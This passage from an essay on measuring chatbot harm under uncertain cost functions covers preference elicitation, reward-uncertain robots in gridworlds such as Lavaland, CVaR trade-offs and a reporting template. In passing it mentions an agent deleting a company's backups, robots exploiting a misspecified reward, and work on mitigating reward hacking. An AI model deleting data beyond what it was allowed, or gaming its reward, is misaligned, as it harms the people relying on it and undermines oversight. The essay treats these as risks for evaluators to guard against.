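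This person gives a 1% chance a weight of about 6% and a 5% chance a weight of about 15%. If the member of the public thinks the same way, her two answers put $s$ between about 7 and 17 instead of between 20 and 100. That whole range is below 46, so B is now safer under every remaining cost function. The same two answers support opposite choices, depending on how the evaluator thinks she handles small probabilities. For rare catastrophes, it may be better to ask people to compare numbers of harms, such as one severe harm against 46 mild ones, although people aren't very good with large numbers either.

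### Choosing the next question

Asking about random gambles wastes people's time, because many of the answers are predictable from earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues instead choose each question based on the answers so far. They approximate the unknown functions with straight segments, so that the functions consistent with the answers form a polyhedron. The method finds a central point of the polyhedron and its longest direction, then looks for two gambles whose comparison cuts through that point, so that either answer rules out a substantial part of the polyhedron.

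With one unknown, the procedure is like guessing a number by repeatedly halving the range. One test estimated the ratio between the value of the largest possible gain and that of the largest possible loss. The simulated person was repeatedly offered a gamble between the two, and the probability of winning was adjusted until the person was indifferent between gambling and doing nothing. Ten questions gave an estimate of 1.0185, compared with a true ratio of 1.0226.

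The main test measured how well the worst-case functions predicted new choices. In each of 20 runs, the researchers generated 100 random comparisons and checked whether these functions gave the same preference as the person's true functions. Agreement reached 98% with 50 questions of each of the three main types, or more than 150 questions in all.

The algorithm did well in this simulation, but the result is a rather weak guide to its use on people. The simulated person never made a mistake and followed cumulative prospect theory exactly. Few volunteers would answer 150 questions about gambles, and fewer would if the gambles involved injured children. Many random comparisons are also easy, whereas a choice between two systems may depend on hard comparisons near the break-even weight.

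People's answers can contradict each other, leaving no cost function that fits them all. *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) examines two remedies. One loosens every constraint by a small margin, and the other allows some fraction of the answers to be wrong. Both make sense for one person who sometimes makes mistakes, but less so for a panel whose members hold different values, because either remedy would treat a minority's consistent opinion as error. It is safer to calculate a separate range for each person and then compare the ranges.

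Cutting the set through its centre is a sensible way to learn a cost function, but asking about the break-even weight is the faster way to choose a system. In the two-question example, the middle of the range from 20 to 100 is 60. If the member of the public put $s$ below 60, the range would still include the break-even weight of 46, and the choice between A and B would remain open.

### Robots that are unsure of their objectives

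Robotics researchers have worked with distributions over cost functions for nearly twenty years, mostly in terms of *reward*, which is cost with the sign reversed. One problem they study is that a robot optimizes the reward function its designer wrote, even in situations the designer never considered.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. If $\tilde w$ is the set of weights in the written reward and $w$ is a candidate for the true one, the probability of the candidate is

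$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ describes what the robot does in the training environment when it follows the written reward, such as how much time it spends on grass. $\beta$ is the designer's competence, $P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before seeing the written reward, and $Z(w)$ corrects for candidates that would score any behaviour highly.

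The test environment was a gridworld called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target and stay off the grass, and tests the reward on maps with no lava. The weight on lava has no effect on behaviour in those maps, so it drops out of the formula and the robot's uncertainty about lava is unchanged. When the robot later encounters lava, it plans for the worst reward among a set of samples from the distribution and goes around. A robot that takes the written reward literally may walk into the lava. The method also worked, though less well, when the robot had no lava detector and could only tell that the ground looked unfamiliar.

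The same applies to severity rubrics. A rubric written for rude or misleading answers will still produce a score for an agent that deletes a company's backups, but that score is very weak evidence of what the rubric's writers would have wanted. An evaluator should allow a wide range of costs for harms that the writers did not have in mind.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also explain why the robot plans for the worst sampled reward rather than the average. A robot that maximised expected reward over a distribution of reward functions would be maximising their mean, so it would behave exactly as if it had no uncertainty.

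Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, look for a compromise between the average and the worst case. Their robot maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}[\psi]$$

where $\psi$ is the expected return under one possible reward function and $\lambda$ sets the balance. This CVaR is an average over the worst *reward functions*, whereas the CVaR of the two chatbots is an average over the worst *outcomes*. If everyone agreed on the cost of a one-in-a-million death, this formula would count it only at its expected value. An evaluator who worries about both rare outcomes and disputed costs has to deal with each separately.

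One of their examples is a factory machine that wears out. Replacing parts has a fairly predictable cost. Doing nothing is usually cheap, but the chance that its true cost is very high grows as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues sampled 2,000 possible cost functions and calculated the best policy for various values of $\lambda$, using the worst 1% for CVaR. With $\lambda = 1$, the best policy is never to repair the machine, because doing nothing is cheaper on average. With $\lambda = 0$, it is to repair the machine always in its oldest state and sometimes in the two states before that. Policies for intermediate values of $\lambda$ gave up a little expected return for a large improvement in the worst cases.

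The choice of reference point also affects what counts as cautious. In another experiment, a robot had seen one demonstration that avoided red squares but didn't reveal how bad they were. When it maximised CVaR of its own return, it took a shortcut through one red square, since white squares might also be bad. When it measured its return against the demonstrator's, it avoided red squares altogether. The reference point also matters when comparing systems. With $s$ between 20 and 100, A could be worse than B by at most 0.52, while B could be worse than A by up to 1.08. Here A has both the lower worst-case absolute cost and the lower worst-case regret, but the two measures don't always agree.

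Most later work adds queries to these methods or extends them to harder problems. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the robot query the designer, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines queries with cautious planning. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends Brown and colleagues' approach to robots with continuous positions and movements. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes how a robot could learn an unknown cost function as it explores, while planning with a pessimistic version of it.

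*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) treats the written reward as imperfect and gives rewards less weight where both models and people are uncertain. This is cautious for benefits, but an evaluator who applied it to harms would recklessly give the least weight to the harms that are least understood.

All of this work helps a system decide what to do. It rarely estimates how often a finished system causes harm, so an evaluator can use its mathematics but little of its evidence.

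### Objections and replies

Worst-case sets can be too wide to guide a decision. If the cost of a severe harm has no upper limit, the comparison between A and B depends on severe harms alone, and A would rank above B even if it mildly harmed nine users in ten. Zhang and colleagues found the set left by their first three types of question "too conservative" and added a fourth type to shrink it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot planning for the worst will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava. Brown and colleagues mention a risk-averse car that never merges onto a busy motorway.

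These are good reasons to gather more answers or to blend the worst case with the average. But a wide interval can also be correct. If the public hasn't decided whether a severe harm is 10 or 1,000 times as bad as a mild one, an evaluator who reports a narrow range is substituting their own judgment for the public's.

A probability distribution over cost functions can also hide a value judgment in what looks like a technical choice. Suppose an evaluator sets the cost of a mild harm to 1, then gives a 90% probability to weights of 1:2:3 and 10% to 1:10:1,000. The average weights are 1, 2.8 and 102.7. A's CVaR is then 2.18 and B's is 3.52, so A is safer. If the evaluator instead sets the cost of a severe harm to 1, the two functions become 0.33:0.67:1 and 0.001:0.01:1, and their average is about 0.30:0.60:1. B is now safer, with a CVaR of 0.15 against A's 0.33. The change of unit reversed the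 ranking, even though the probabilities and the ratios between harms within each function stayed the same.

This happens because averaging requires the costs in one function to be comparable with the costs in the other, and neither set of weights makes them comparable. To expose the problem, the evaluator has to publish the unit as well as the probabilities, and check whether another unit changes the ranking. A distribution is easier to defend when the uncertainty is about facts, such as the cost of repairing a machine, than when it is about values.

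The prior can also leave out the true cost function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If every candidate cost function gives no weight to frightening a pedestrian, their average will give it none either.

Finally, a single agreed definition is easier to audit. An inspector can check whether a company counted its severe harms correctly, but would struggle to check a range over all admissible cost functions, and a company with six definitions can advertise whichever one makes it look best. For routine compliance, this objection seems essentially right to me. Road-safety agencies manage with conventional injury scales that nobody thinks are perfect, and years of figures on the same scale are very useful.

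When a decision concerns new or disputed harms, the public has little reason to trust a single definition, even though it gives the inspector something precise to check.

An evaluator can name one primary definition before testing and report the figures from alternative definitions beside the primary one. The primary figure is the one to audit, and the others show whether a reasonable change of definition would have reversed the decision.

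### A reporting template

The entries on the right assume a single test of 100,000 outputs from each chatbot, graded without errors. If a judge graded the outputs, its error rates would widen the intervals.

| Item | Entry for systems A and B |
|---|---|
| Population and unit | 100,000 outputs per system, drawn at random from ordinary use; rates are per output |
| Primary definition, with the date it was fixed | Moderate harm or worse, fixed before testing |
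| Primary result, with 95% sampling interval | A: 100 per 100,000 (81 to 122). B: 80 per 100,000 (63 to 100) |
| Result under other thresholds | Severe only: A 10 (5 to 18), B 30 (20 to 43). Any harm: A 1,000, B 380 |
| Share of outputs that the primary and "severe only" definitions label differently | A: 0.09%. B: 0.05% |
| CVaR at 1%, with the weights | 1:2:3 gives A 1.11, B 0.49. 1:8:24 gives A 1.86, B 1.42. 1:10:1,000 gives A 11.8, B 30.8 |
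| Break-even weight, with sampling interval | With moderate harm at 8, A is safer if severe harm is more than 46 times as bad as mild harm (27 to 123) |
| Limits on admissible cost functions, and who set them | Mild 1, moderate 2 to 10, severe 3 to 1,000 and at least as high as moderate; name the panel and record any dissent |
| Difference in CVaR across those functions | From 0.80 in B's favour to 19.3 in A's |
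| What more testing would settle | Whether B really has a lower rate of moderate-or-worse harm, and a more precise break-even weight |
| What more testing would not settle | Whether one severe harm is worse than 30 mild and 2 moderate ones |
| Records kept | Every raw grade, the grading instructions and the code for recalculating the results with other weights |
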